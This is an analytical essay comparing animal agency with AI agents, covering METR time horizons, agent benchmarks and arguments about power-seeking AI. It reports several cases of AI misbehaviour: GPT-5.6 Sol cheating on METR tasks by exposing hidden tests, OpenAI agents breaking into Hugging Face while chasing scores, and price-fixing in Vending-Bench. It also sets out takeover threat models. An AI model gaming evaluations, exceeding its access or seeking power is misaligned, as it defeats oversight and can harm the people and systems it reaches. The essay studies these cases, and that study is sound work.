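|---|---|---|---|
| No agency | | The nematode *C. elegans* | |
| Goal-directed | Ancient vertebrates | Lizards | A goal, and attention to whatever matters for reaching it |
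| Intentional | Ancient mammals | Squirrels | Forming a plan before acting, and control over lower-level behaviour |
| Rational | Ancient apes | Great apes | Comparing plans by imagining how each would turn out |
| Socially normative | Ancient humans | Children and adults | Shared goals and norms |

Foraging shows the difference between the nematode and the lizard. The worm moves about, and food either enters its mouth or doesn't. As emptywheel's *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency* explains, this wouldn't work for an animal that lives on insects, which move unpredictably. A lizard has to leave its hiding place, go where there are insects and pick out a particular one. According to a review by the blogger pekrau, Tomasello says mammals then evolved a second tier of decision-making, which supervises the first and leaves more room for learning, because they had to compete with other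 goal-directed animals, including their own kind.

The last stage involves cooperation. After chimpanzees kill a monkey together, each grabs what it can, and they don't distinguish those who hunted from those who only came to eat. emptywheel's *Socially Normative Agency* contrasts them with children as young as three, who agree to work together on a task that needs two people.

Animals on other branches of the evolutionary tree don't fit the order of Tomasello's stages. In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues reported that western scrub jays stored food in the compartment where they had learned to expect no breakfast the next morning. Jays are birds, so whatever planning this involves probably evolved separately from planning in squirrels. The digger wasp that looks after several nests at once is an insect, and so even more distantly related to squirrels. Tomasello can fairly answer that he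 set out to reconstruct only the route to human agency, but then his order may not be the only possible one.

Living animals are also imperfect stand-ins for extinct ones, since lizards have been evolving for as long as people have. And Tomasello may have put the lower limit of agency in the wrong place. He counts *C. elegans* as having no agency at all, but it can learn to avoid bacteria that have made it ill, so it has one of Chai and Railton's seven capacities.

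Even if Tomasello has the order right, the order is weak evidence of how hard each capacity was to obtain. Life is more than 3.5 billion years old, vertebrates roughly 500 million, mammals roughly 200 million and apes about 25 million. So the simplest stage took over 3 billion years to arrive and all the others together took about 500 million. The long first wait doesn't show that chasing insects was the hardest capacity, because much of it passed before there were any large animals or any insects to chase. A capacity can be late because the body it needs is late, or because it wasn't useful earlier.

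### Games, knowledge and tools

Planning came early in AI, within closed games. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 using rules and evaluations that people had written. AlphaZero did without these, and Chai and Railton report its developers' view that it played better as they removed human input. Planning in a game is a solved problem because the rules never change, the program can practise millions of times, and the result of every game is clear.

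Broad knowledge came next. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from law to astronomy. GPT-3 got about 44% right, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-4 got about 86% in March 2023. Current models score close to the most such a test can measure. The training was very expensive, but developers didn't need a separate method for each subject, because the models learned them all at once by predicting text.

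Soon afterwards, agents based on GPT-4 could use tools. Chai and Railton give the example of an agent asked to buy a cinema ticket. Without further instructions, it might check what is on in town, read reviews and consider which films the user has liked before.

How well agents use tools depends on whether the tools are digital or physical. Chai and Railton consider digital agents, which write software and use websites, among the most commercially mature. Robots remain largely in research and early deployment. In their example, a household robot that keeps the kitchen stocked would have to open the fridge, move things to see behind them, find the dates on the packaging and put everything back without knocking anyone over. An adult would find this dull and easy, but Chai and Railton think it takes more complex reasoning and planning than answering questions does.

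Even digital work gets harder when the setting is realistic. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test that gives agents up to eight hours per task in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. In a finance task, the agent may have to find what it needs among thousands of files. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the best agent, based on Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded at 12% of the tasks, and that no model completed any legal task. SemiAnalysis thinks safety filters lowered some models' scores, because leaving out the three fields where the filters intervened moves GPT-6 Astra from third place to first. But filters in those three fields don't explain the results in law.

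### Keeping going

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) proposed the best-known measure of how well agents handle long tasks, the *time horizon*. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

To measure it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks as quickly as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed. Agents then attempt the same tasks, six times each, and METR fits a curve to their results:

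P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is one half.

GPT-5's 50% horizon in August 2025 was 2 hours 17 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. These give a β of about 0.81, and the curve then predicts 66% success on one-hour tasks and 26% on eight-hour ones. If the curve held at the extremes, GPT-5 would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

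The table gives the horizons METR found for several models. The horizons for o3 and GPT-5 appear in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread by tdo (2025). The 50% figure for Claude Opus 4.5 appears in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), and the 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview appears in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

| Model | Reported | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
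|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 50 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 h | about 4 h |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable. METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, and in March it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the 50% figure for Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours. But the gap between the columns is far too large for these changes to explain. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. An agent can sometimes complete tasks much longer than those it can be trusted with.

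METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Mythos Preview's result therefore shows that the model exceeded the range the test can measure reliably, but not whether its true time horizon is 20 hours or 100.

METR also warns against several misreadings. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people, partly because they can often write a program in one go. Nor does it mean that an agent can do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours. METR times people who are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who knew the project would be quicker. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer standards.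 These misreadings matter because people often share the graph to suggest that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes.

#### Long tasks outside METR's suite

Companies have begun to publish how well agents do on their employees' real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, covered tasks that the company's researchers had given to agents. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. So successes at this length usually involved some human persistence or judgement.

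OpenAI's November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration*, estimated how often agents finished tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. This improvement was fast, but OpenAI cautioned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

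From this kind of data, Naam estimates that agents are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. METR's trend, projected to current models, would suggest horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Naam's figure for OpenAI is much lower than the company's but doesn't contradict it. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so accepting slightly lower reliability allows much longer tasks. Extending the line through OpenAI's two October figures gives 50% success at a little over two hours and 80% at about 15 minutes.

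Part of the gap between benchmark and office performance comes from measuring task length differently. According to Naam, a specialist may need only a tenth of the time that METR's testers do, so a four-hour task on METR's scale could be a 24-minute task on OpenAI's. That would reduce his factors of 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. The rest of the gap is presumably due to the messiness of real work.

Simulations test a different kind of long task, made up of thousands of easy steps. In Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson's 2025 vending machine simulation, an agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock, sets prices and collects the money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some. Models misread delivery dates, lost track of their orders, or got stuck in long digressions from which they rarely recovered. In one run, Claude treated the business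 as closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's context filled up, so forgetting wasn't the obvious cause. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, also starting with $500, was finishing a simulated year in a newer version of the test with about $8,000 on average. This was a large improvement in keeping to a goal, but the price-fixing described earlier shows that the model could still pursue the goal in unacceptable ways.

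### Learning, checking and starting

#### Learning after deployment

Most models stop learning when their training ends, although the software around them can save notes for the next session. Chai and Railton think this is no longer enough for agents that face new tasks in new environments. They cite *test-time training*, which changes a model's parameters slightly while it works, as a recent advance.

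Developers can produce lasting learning by training a model further on recent events. But new training can damage old skills, a problem researchers have known about since the 1980s, and a model that changes for each customer is harder to test. Lasting learning evolved early, since even an animal as simple as a nematode can adjust to its own experience without anyone retraining it, but it has been slow to become routine in AI.

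METR's time horizon can't measure how much this matters, because it compares agents with people who are new to the project and so lack the advantage of having learned on the job.

#### Monitoring one's own errors

Tomasello argues that some self-monitoring is present from the first stage of agency. A lizard that misses an insect can see that it missed. A programming agent can likewise see that a test has failed, and agents are good at responding to such signals. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of other models, compared with 35% for launching the training and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

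AI agents are worse at correcting their mistakes when there is no obvious sign of an error. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that people need considerable effort to correct. An agent that noticed those mistakes would presumably have fixed or admitted them.

METR has started to test this kind of judgement. In September, METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release using only five tasks, one of which was assessing conceptual arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave a broader update in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. The models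 also had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Still, the best models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on that task within a year.

The difference probably comes from how developers train these systems. Reinforcement learning rewards good results, so it needs a way to recognize them. A computer can check a proof or a program thousands of times an hour, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was good. If this explanation is right, judging one's own work is hard to train because good feedback is scarce.

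Consistency is a related problem. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's claim that its newest model answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and other analysis correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally difficult, the model would be right on 91% of single attempts. A person who relies on a single answer needs to know whether it is one of the wrong ones, and the model needs a way to detect this too.

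#### Starting without a prompt

It is easy to make an AI system start by itself, since a short program can prompt it every morning. It is harder to build one that correctly identifies something worth doing that nobody mentioned.

Agents already do this within a task, as the cinema example shows. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went much further when they set up a message board and divided the work among hundreds of volunteers, which nobody had asked them to do. But they began all this while trying to get passing scores on tasks OpenAI had set. Chai and Railton say people still specify most of the goals of current AI agents, which are free to choose only the steps towards them.

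OpenAI's reports contain some evidence about larger choices. In September, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities. Share of text is a weak measure, because even the most important decision may fit in one sentence. Interviews in the November report are more informative. Researchers who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers doing the same job described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in two other areas still attributed every idea they named to people.

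A person opened each conversation, so none of this shows that agents would have begun the research unprompted, or that they couldn't have. Companies have obvious reasons not to let a system choose its own projects, so initiative may be rare partly because few people want to buy systems that have it.

### Whether the order runs backwards

In Tomasello's account, animals could pursue goals steadily hundreds of millions of years before any of them could compare plans, and only people accumulate knowledge in a shared culture. Language models seem to have developed in the opposite order, absorbing the products of that culture first and learning to keep at a task later. They still lack a lizard's ability to find its way around and catch things.

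In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He suggested that the older skills had been evolving for so long that people find them effortless and underestimate their difficulty. If he is right, skills that evolved recently should be easy to build.

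The comparison is helpful, but it fits only part of the history. Machines had steady goals before they had broad knowledge. Thermostats are much older than language models, and AlphaZero could pursue a win through a hundred moves without knowing anything about the world outside the board. In systems that combine the two and work in the open world, broad knowledge came first.

There are also different kinds of knowledge. A lizard must know a good deal about where insects are and how they move, though it can't tell us what they are made of. The theorem of Richens and colleagues suggests that any agent able to pursue many long-term goals needs knowledge like the lizard's. Language models began with knowledge that people had written down, which is mostly of other kinds, and had much less practice at finding out what their own actions do.

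A simpler explanation for the order than the age of each skill is that developers first obtained the capacities they had the most data for. The internet contains a lot of text about chemistry, but very few complete records of somebody spending three weeks on a project, including the dead ends. There is even less data on how it feels to reach behind a jar. Unlike Moravec's explanation, this one predicts that the order could change if companies collected different data, such as by recording office workers or running thousands of robots.

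Chai and Railton might resist the idea of a reversal. They argue that intelligence and agency had to evolve together, because animals learn about the world by acting on it. Language models are at least a partial counterexample, since they acquired a great deal of intelligence by predicting what people had written. But those people learned much of what they wrote by acting, so the models' intelligence may still depend on human agency.

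### Does slow progress mean that something is missing?

Agents can fail at long tasks simply because small errors multiply, so these failures don't establish that they lack some essential ingredient of agency, such as goals of their own. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of such tasks. If it improves to 99.9%, it will finish 90%. It would then seem persistent rather than unreliable, although only its error rate had changed.

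METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary of Bloom and colleagues' paper, supports this picture. It reports that agents seem to struggle more with putting together long sequences of actions than with single steps. The steady growth of time horizons also supports it, because if a necessary part were missing, we might expect progress to stop at some task length until somebody supplied that part.

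But accumulated slips can't explain every failure. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Random slips would have produced mixed results on nearly all of them. GPT-5 lacked something it needed for the tasks it always failed, though that may have been a particular skill and not a general capacity for agency.

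Rapid progress on a benchmark doesn't show that agents have every capacity they need, because the benchmark may not require the missing ones. An agent that learned nothing from one month to the next could still do very well on METR's tasks, since each one assumes that whoever attempts it is new to the work. To find out whether lasting learning matters, someone would have to give an agent and a person the same job for several months and see whether the person became better at it than the agent.

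A stronger case for a missing ingredient would need a failure that persists despite larger models, more training and better scaffolding, but disappears when somebody adds the proposed ingredient. The breakdowns in Vending-Bench once looked like a candidate, but later models have done much better at running the business. Developers don't publish everything they change, so we can't be certain that scale, training and scaffolding alone explain the improvement.

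### Does success mean agency?

An agent can also complete a 12-hour task without the persistence a person would need to work for 12 hours. If a model already knows how to write the program, it can produce in a few minutes what takes a person a day of trial and error. The task then fails to test persistence, as it was meant to, because the model relied on knowledge instead.

METR tries to guard against one version of this problem. It would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because separate people could solve them in parallel. Its example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. Such a task requires something to keep track of the goal, but the score doesn't show whether that is the model, its notes, the software around it or, in OpenAI's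 offices, a researcher who steps in when the work goes wrong.

Scores also depend on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the estimate depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and on another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

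METR usually times people to find out how difficult a task is. A run that succeeds by cheating doesn't show that the model can handle that difficulty, because the model avoided it. But the run may be better evidence of agency than an honest solution, because the model met an obstacle, found a way round it that nobody had suggested, and still reached a high score. A model that writes the correct program at the first attempt meets no obstacle, so we don't learn how it would have responded to one.

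## What a forecast of agentic AI has to assume about agency

People who forecast agentic AI often care less about whether it will finish long tasks than about whether it will try to take control away from people. A common argument connects the two:

1. Agentic AI is more useful than other AI, so companies will build it.
2. Agentic systems pursue goals.
3. Systems that pursue goals seek power, because power helps with almost any goal.
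4. So companies will build AI that seeks power.

The conclusion follows only if "agent" and "goal" mean the same thing throughout the argument. The claim about usefulness is most plausible in the product sense, in which an agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. Such a system pursues goals, at least in the sense that it returns to its task after a setback. But Dung applies his minimal notion of goal-directedness even to bacteria, because they reliably avoid harmful stimuli, and bacteria don't seek power. To want power as a means, a system must be sensitive to how getting one thing now can help it get another later, which Dung treats as part of planning. Someone could therefore accept each premise in a different sense and have no reason to accept the conclusion.

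### Definitions made for the argument

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith avoided this problem by choosing one kind of system at the start and keeping to it. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is about systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They must also have two other properties:

- *Agentic planning*: they make and carry out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
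- *Strategic awareness*: those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the world.

Carlsmith's argument then has six premises about what will happen by 2070. The first two are that it will be possible and affordable to build such systems, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. The third is that it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use. The fourth is that some of the systems in use will seek power on a large scale, causing perhaps a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and the sixth is that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiplies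 them. If each were 80% likely, the catastrophe would have a probability of about 26%.

*Beyond Catastrophe* points out that Carlsmith chose his definition to fit the kind of thinking that arguments about the value of power apply to. This makes the step from agency to power-seeking easier to defend, but he then has to show that companies will want to build this kind of system. He gives three reasons to expect such systems: planners are useful, the available techniques may favour them, and planning may be a by-product of sophistication.

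The definition can still change when other people use it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) pairs strategic awareness with the claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A model could know both without having any idea how to gain power.

In 2020 Richard Ngo divided goal-directed agency into six traits, each of which comes in degrees. He called the list a starting point.

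| Trait | What the system does | Example of a system without it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and affects it | A physics model that leaves itself out |
| Planning | Considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones | A system that only ever splits questions into smaller questions |
| Consequentialism | Chooses plans by the value of their outcomes | A strict rule-follower |
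| Scale | Cares about effects that are distant in space and time | An agent that cares only about the room it is in |
| Coherence | Works as a whole towards the plan it judges best | A group whose members compete |
| Flexibility | Changes its plans as circumstances change | An agent that can carry out a plan but not rethink it |

A language model agent that repairs software seems to have some planning and flexibility, but the repair doesn't require it to care what happens next year. Ngo thought developers were unlikely to train AI directly on large, long-term goals, because training tasks are small. Such goals would have to come from smaller ones by generalisation. This has happened in people, some of whom hope to influence the world for centuries, although evolution never selected for that.

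Ngo also noted that agency isn't enough for power-seeking, because a system with all six traits might aim to remain subordinate to people. Agency also isn't always necessary for gaining power, since people could hand power to a system that never sought it.

### Whether the useful kind is the dangerous kind

People usually give three reasons to expect goal-directed AI. Markets will reward it, training may produce it by accident, and a system with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make itself more coherent. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that each may be a reason to expect a different kind of goal-directedness, and that perhaps none of these is the kind that makes most goals dangerous.

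In her view, the clearly dangerous kind of agency is utility maximisation. A maximiser has a reason to control anything that could affect its goal, so it comes into conflict with others whose goals look harmless. Someone who wants everything red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could agree on red cubes, but they may fight over the energy needed to make them.

No physical system can maximise utility exactly, so Grace calls anything that pushes towards a goal without maximising a *pseudo-agent*. She imagines a series of them, starting with a thermostat and then one that also controls the windows. The series ends with a system that renovates the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. People are somewhere in between. A system made of a huge number of reflexes ("if you are in the hallway, go north") might tidy a house reliably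 without ever looking for a strange new way to do it.

She thinks markets create incentives both for and against more agency. Customers want a system that can work out for itself how to reach an objective. But if maximisers do damage whenever someone states their goals slightly wrongly, customers have a reason to prefer systems that are much less agentic. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw.

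Grace accepts that coherence arguments favour maximisation more directly, but she doubts that a system that corrects itself must become a maximiser. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and decides to value them the same as pears. Its preferences are still circular. She admits that such failed corrections are probably rarer than successful ones, so the example shows only that self-correction isn't guaranteed to lead to maximisation.

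In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply that earlier work already answers Grace's points, or that a slight change to the argument avoids them. One possible change is to drop the claim about what useful AI will typically be like, because a world full of harmless pseudo-agents would still be in danger if it also contained one very capable maximiser. This version is easier to defend, but it is a forecast about the most extreme system, and demand from ordinary customers is weak evidence for that forecast.

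A different reply is that companies are already aiming for the properties that matter. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith lists what a system needs before it would seek power as a means to something else. It must be able to plan, and planning must drive its behaviour, which isn't true of every model that can write a plan. It must stick to the plan long enough to carry it out and consider seizing power as an option. It must also care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to take over extra computers, even if they would help.

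Carlsmith thinks that existing agents already meet many of these conditions and that anyone who asks an AI to "run this company" wants a system that meets most of them. He is less sure about long-term goals, because many valuable tasks are short, although some, such as managing a retirement portfolio, are not.

Events since 2022 partly support this reply. Grace didn't expect reflex-based systems to find new and strange routes to a goal, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 found one, so they were further along her series than a house-tidying robot. But they seem mainly to have wanted passing scores, which don't require lasting control over anybody, so Grace's distinction between pursuing a goal cleverly and wanting to control everything is still useful.

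#### When seeking power is worth it

Even a system that meets all these conditions may have no good reason to seek power. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money if it means living in hiding, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how much she fears getting caught, and how happy she is in her job.

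Suppose she values the money at 100, lying and stealing at −30, getting caught at −80, and keeping her job at 20. With a 50% chance of success, the theft is worth 0.5 × (100 − 30) − 0.5 × 80 = −5, which is less than the 20 from keeping her job, so she doesn't steal. She would need more than a two-thirds chance of success to prefer the theft.

The claim that systems with goals seek power is strongest when success is nearly certain. The risk of failure then hardly matters, and a system that dislikes one route to power can take another. Carlsmith thinks much of the classic literature was written with this situation in mind, with a single superintelligent system that could easily take over the world. With a weaker system, people can change its goals or its options, just as they prevent crime both by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by locking doors.

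Researchers have tried to prove that artificial agents are likely to seek power, but Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems face five challenges. So a forecaster can't treat power-seeking as a proven consequence of having goals.

### Whether agents replace tools

The argument also assumes that companies won't be content with tools, which answer questions and leave people to act. In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen gave two reasons to expect agents to beat tools. A person who has to approve every step slows a system down, so a company that removes the person will outcompete one that doesn't. Agents should also become more intelligent, because they can choose what data to collect and which experiments and calculations to run.

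In 2019, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that AI could reach superhuman ability as a collection of services, each with a bounded task. Some of the services would develop new services, so even rapid progress wouldn't require a single agent with goals of its own, though he accepted that people could build such agents.

Gwern was right about which way products would go, although progress was uneven. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) cites a September 2025 report that Anthropic's coding agent was earning more than $500 million a year and that its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. Agents that book trips or order food, however, had struggled to attract users. Agents do some of what Gwern expected, such as deciding what to look up and which experiments to run. But in 2026 people at OpenAI were still stepping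 in during many long tasks, so companies had not yet removed people from the work to make it faster.

Drexler was right that much of this work comes in bounded pieces. A company typically gives an agent one job, and the agent stops when the job is done. He was less accurate in imagining that mostly specialised services would do the work, since today one general model can write a program, review it and answer a customer's email.

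Whether agents have replaced tools depends partly on whether we count products or models. Agent products have taken over some work that people used to do with a chatbot's help. But the same model can answer a question as a tool and then repair a program as an agent. Gwern and Drexler argued about which kind of system companies would build, and companies have built models that customers can use as either.

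### Forecasts for the end of 2025

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Ngo tried to make predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) precise by comparing AI with people who have limited time. A system is a *t-AGI* if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. For example, a one-minute AGI would be better than most experts at explaining a short text if they had a minute, and a one-month AGI would be better at starting a company if they had a month. He then listed things he thought were more likely than not by the end of 2025. The verdicts below on some of them are rough.

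| Prediction | Outcome | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| AI will design, write and distribute whole apps, except the most complex | Probably right | |
| AI will beat anyone at any computer task that takes an office worker ten minutes | Wrong | Mostly pace |
| AI will beat anyone, averaged over many fields, at writing effective plans | Unclear | Concept |
| AI will understand its own situation as well as people understand theirs | Unclear | Concept |
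| AI systems will cooperate on a complex task without training for it | Unmistakable only in 2026 | Pace, if there was an error |
| People will still be better at pursuing a plan over several days | Right | |

The prediction about ten-minute tasks failed because agents weren't reliable enough. On METR's curve, Claude Opus 4.5, released near the deadline, would fail about one in eight software tasks of that length, and agents were less reliable at ordinary office work. The prediction about plans is harder to grade because a written plan may be persuasive but ineffective. The agents that attacked Hugging Face clearly cooperated on a large scale, but they fit the prediction only if OpenAI hadn't trained them to work together.

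Ngo's list rightly draws an important distinction between writing plans and carrying them out. He expected AI to be better than people at writing plans while people were still better at carrying them out over several days. Someone who treated "planning" as a single capacity would have expected AI to surpass people at both at the same time. Ngo added that a written plan is of limited use, since the best plan is often to try something, see what happens and try again.

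His guess about speed shows how hard it can be to tell whether a forecast got the pace wrong or used a different concept from the later measurement. Asked when AI would stay coherent over several days, he supposed that the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs and that t would grow tenfold every year and a half. That put the answer six or seven years away and gives a t of about 100 seconds for 2026. METR's 50% time horizon reached at least 16 hours in May 2026, more than 500 times as long. If the two numbers measured the same thing, his guess, which he called haphazard, would have been far too slow. But a t-AGI must beat most experts at most cognitive tasks, a much higher standard than completing half of METR's mostly technical tasks.

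In a comment, Steven Byrnes questioned whether time is the right measure. Summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month. But the designer spends the month building up concepts that aren't on the internet, and Byrnes thought language models would never manage this without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at the same time, but expected it to happen closer together than people would otherwise think.

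#### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed story about how AI might develop over the next few years, though not quite a forecast. Its co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its timeline roughly matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, so even he thought slower progress was about as likely as faster progress.

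The story predicted that in 2025 personal assistants would be able to order a burrito but would struggle to find users, while coding agents would work more like employees. Agents would be impressive in theory but unreliable in practice. When AI Futures Project graded the story in February 2026, it concluded that most of these predictions were on pace and that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed.

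That 65% combines several kinds of result. The story predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best real score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast. The team got 65% by averaging over categories, but averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, because seven of them were about computing power. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon was either on pace or a third too slow, depending on whether it is compared with the team's model or with a graph that the team had drawn incorrectly.

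The forecast was wrong about how fast coding scores would rise, but its error about how much AI speeds up research seems to have been conceptual. AI Futures Project explains that the team's estimate of the speed-up for early 2025 was already too high, because METR hadn't yet published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI. By the end of 2025, the team thought the real speed-up was about what they had estimated at the start of the year. One reader was surprised that the speed-up had fallen behind the forecast while agents were completing longer tasks. But an agent's ability to finish a task alone is a poor guide to how much it speeds up the people around it. Another reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* noted that software engineering involves much more than separate coding tasks.

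The story also predicted that a leading company would have a model "great at helping with AI research" by late 2025. In grading this prediction, the team said AI was helping a lot with coding but less with other parts of research, though they added that they hadn't predicted it would be great at all of them. Because the prediction didn't specify how many parts a model has to help with, it is hard to tell whether it was wrong.

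The team may have been too generous in grading a passage about how training gives a model "drives", such as a drive to understand its task clearly. They marked the passage as already true when they published it. That grade is fair if a drive is a tendency in behaviour. But if a drive has to be a desire that belongs to the model, researchers still disagree about whether models have any, and the team's good record of forecasting revenue doesn't help settle that question.

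### What a forecaster has to decide

Forecasters can disagree about the future even if they agree on every current measurement, because the term "agentic AI" leaves several questions open. A forecaster can avoid some of these questions by predicting a specific behaviour, such as filing a tax return without help.

A forecast of agentic AI has to assume which property makes a system agentic. "Agentic AI will be common by 2028" is a safe prediction if it means models with tools, but a very bold one if it means systems that maintain themselves. A forecast can avoid this ambiguity by naming a behaviour that people can check without a theory of agency. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* looks at a forecast of "powerful AI", which Anthropic had at least defined with a list of properties, such as matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research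 offers a narrower forecast for early 2027, that AI will succeed more often than not at tasks that would take a skilled research engineer, new to the problem, a full working day.

A forecast can also depend on what counts as one agent. Suppose a company has two copies of a model check each program, and each copy misses 10% of faults. Someone who treats the copies as separate agents may expect both to miss a fault only 1% of the time, while someone who treats them as one agent working twice will expect the same blind spots and a figure close to 10%. The forecaster doesn't need to decide what counts as one agent if the forecast is about the whole arrangement, such as how many faults reach customers. A forecast of the number of AI agents does require that decision, since one model can have a million running copies.

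A forecast also has to assume something about whose goals the system will pursue. If an agent only takes on the goals people give it, harm should rise and fall with the number of people who ask for something harmful, and changing the instruction should change the behaviour. If training gives it goals of its own, we should expect it to sometimes resist correction even when every user means well. A forecaster doesn't have to choose between these assumptions to predict how often agents will ignore an order to stop in a particular test, but they lead to different predictions about untested situations.

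Whether an agent's capacities arrive together affects what counts as a warning. If they do, a system that becomes good at planning will soon be persistent and have long-term goals too, so progress in one capacity is evidence about the rest. If they don't, as Bengio and colleagues hope, there could be a long period in which systems plan very well but don't want anything. Ngo thought AI might do scientific research before it had anything like human desires, because capacities need training to develop and training on question-answering may not develop desires. Carlsmith expects people to get a lot of useful work from systems that lack one or more of his conditions. A forecast that gives each behaviour its own date doesn't depend on whether the capacities arrive together.

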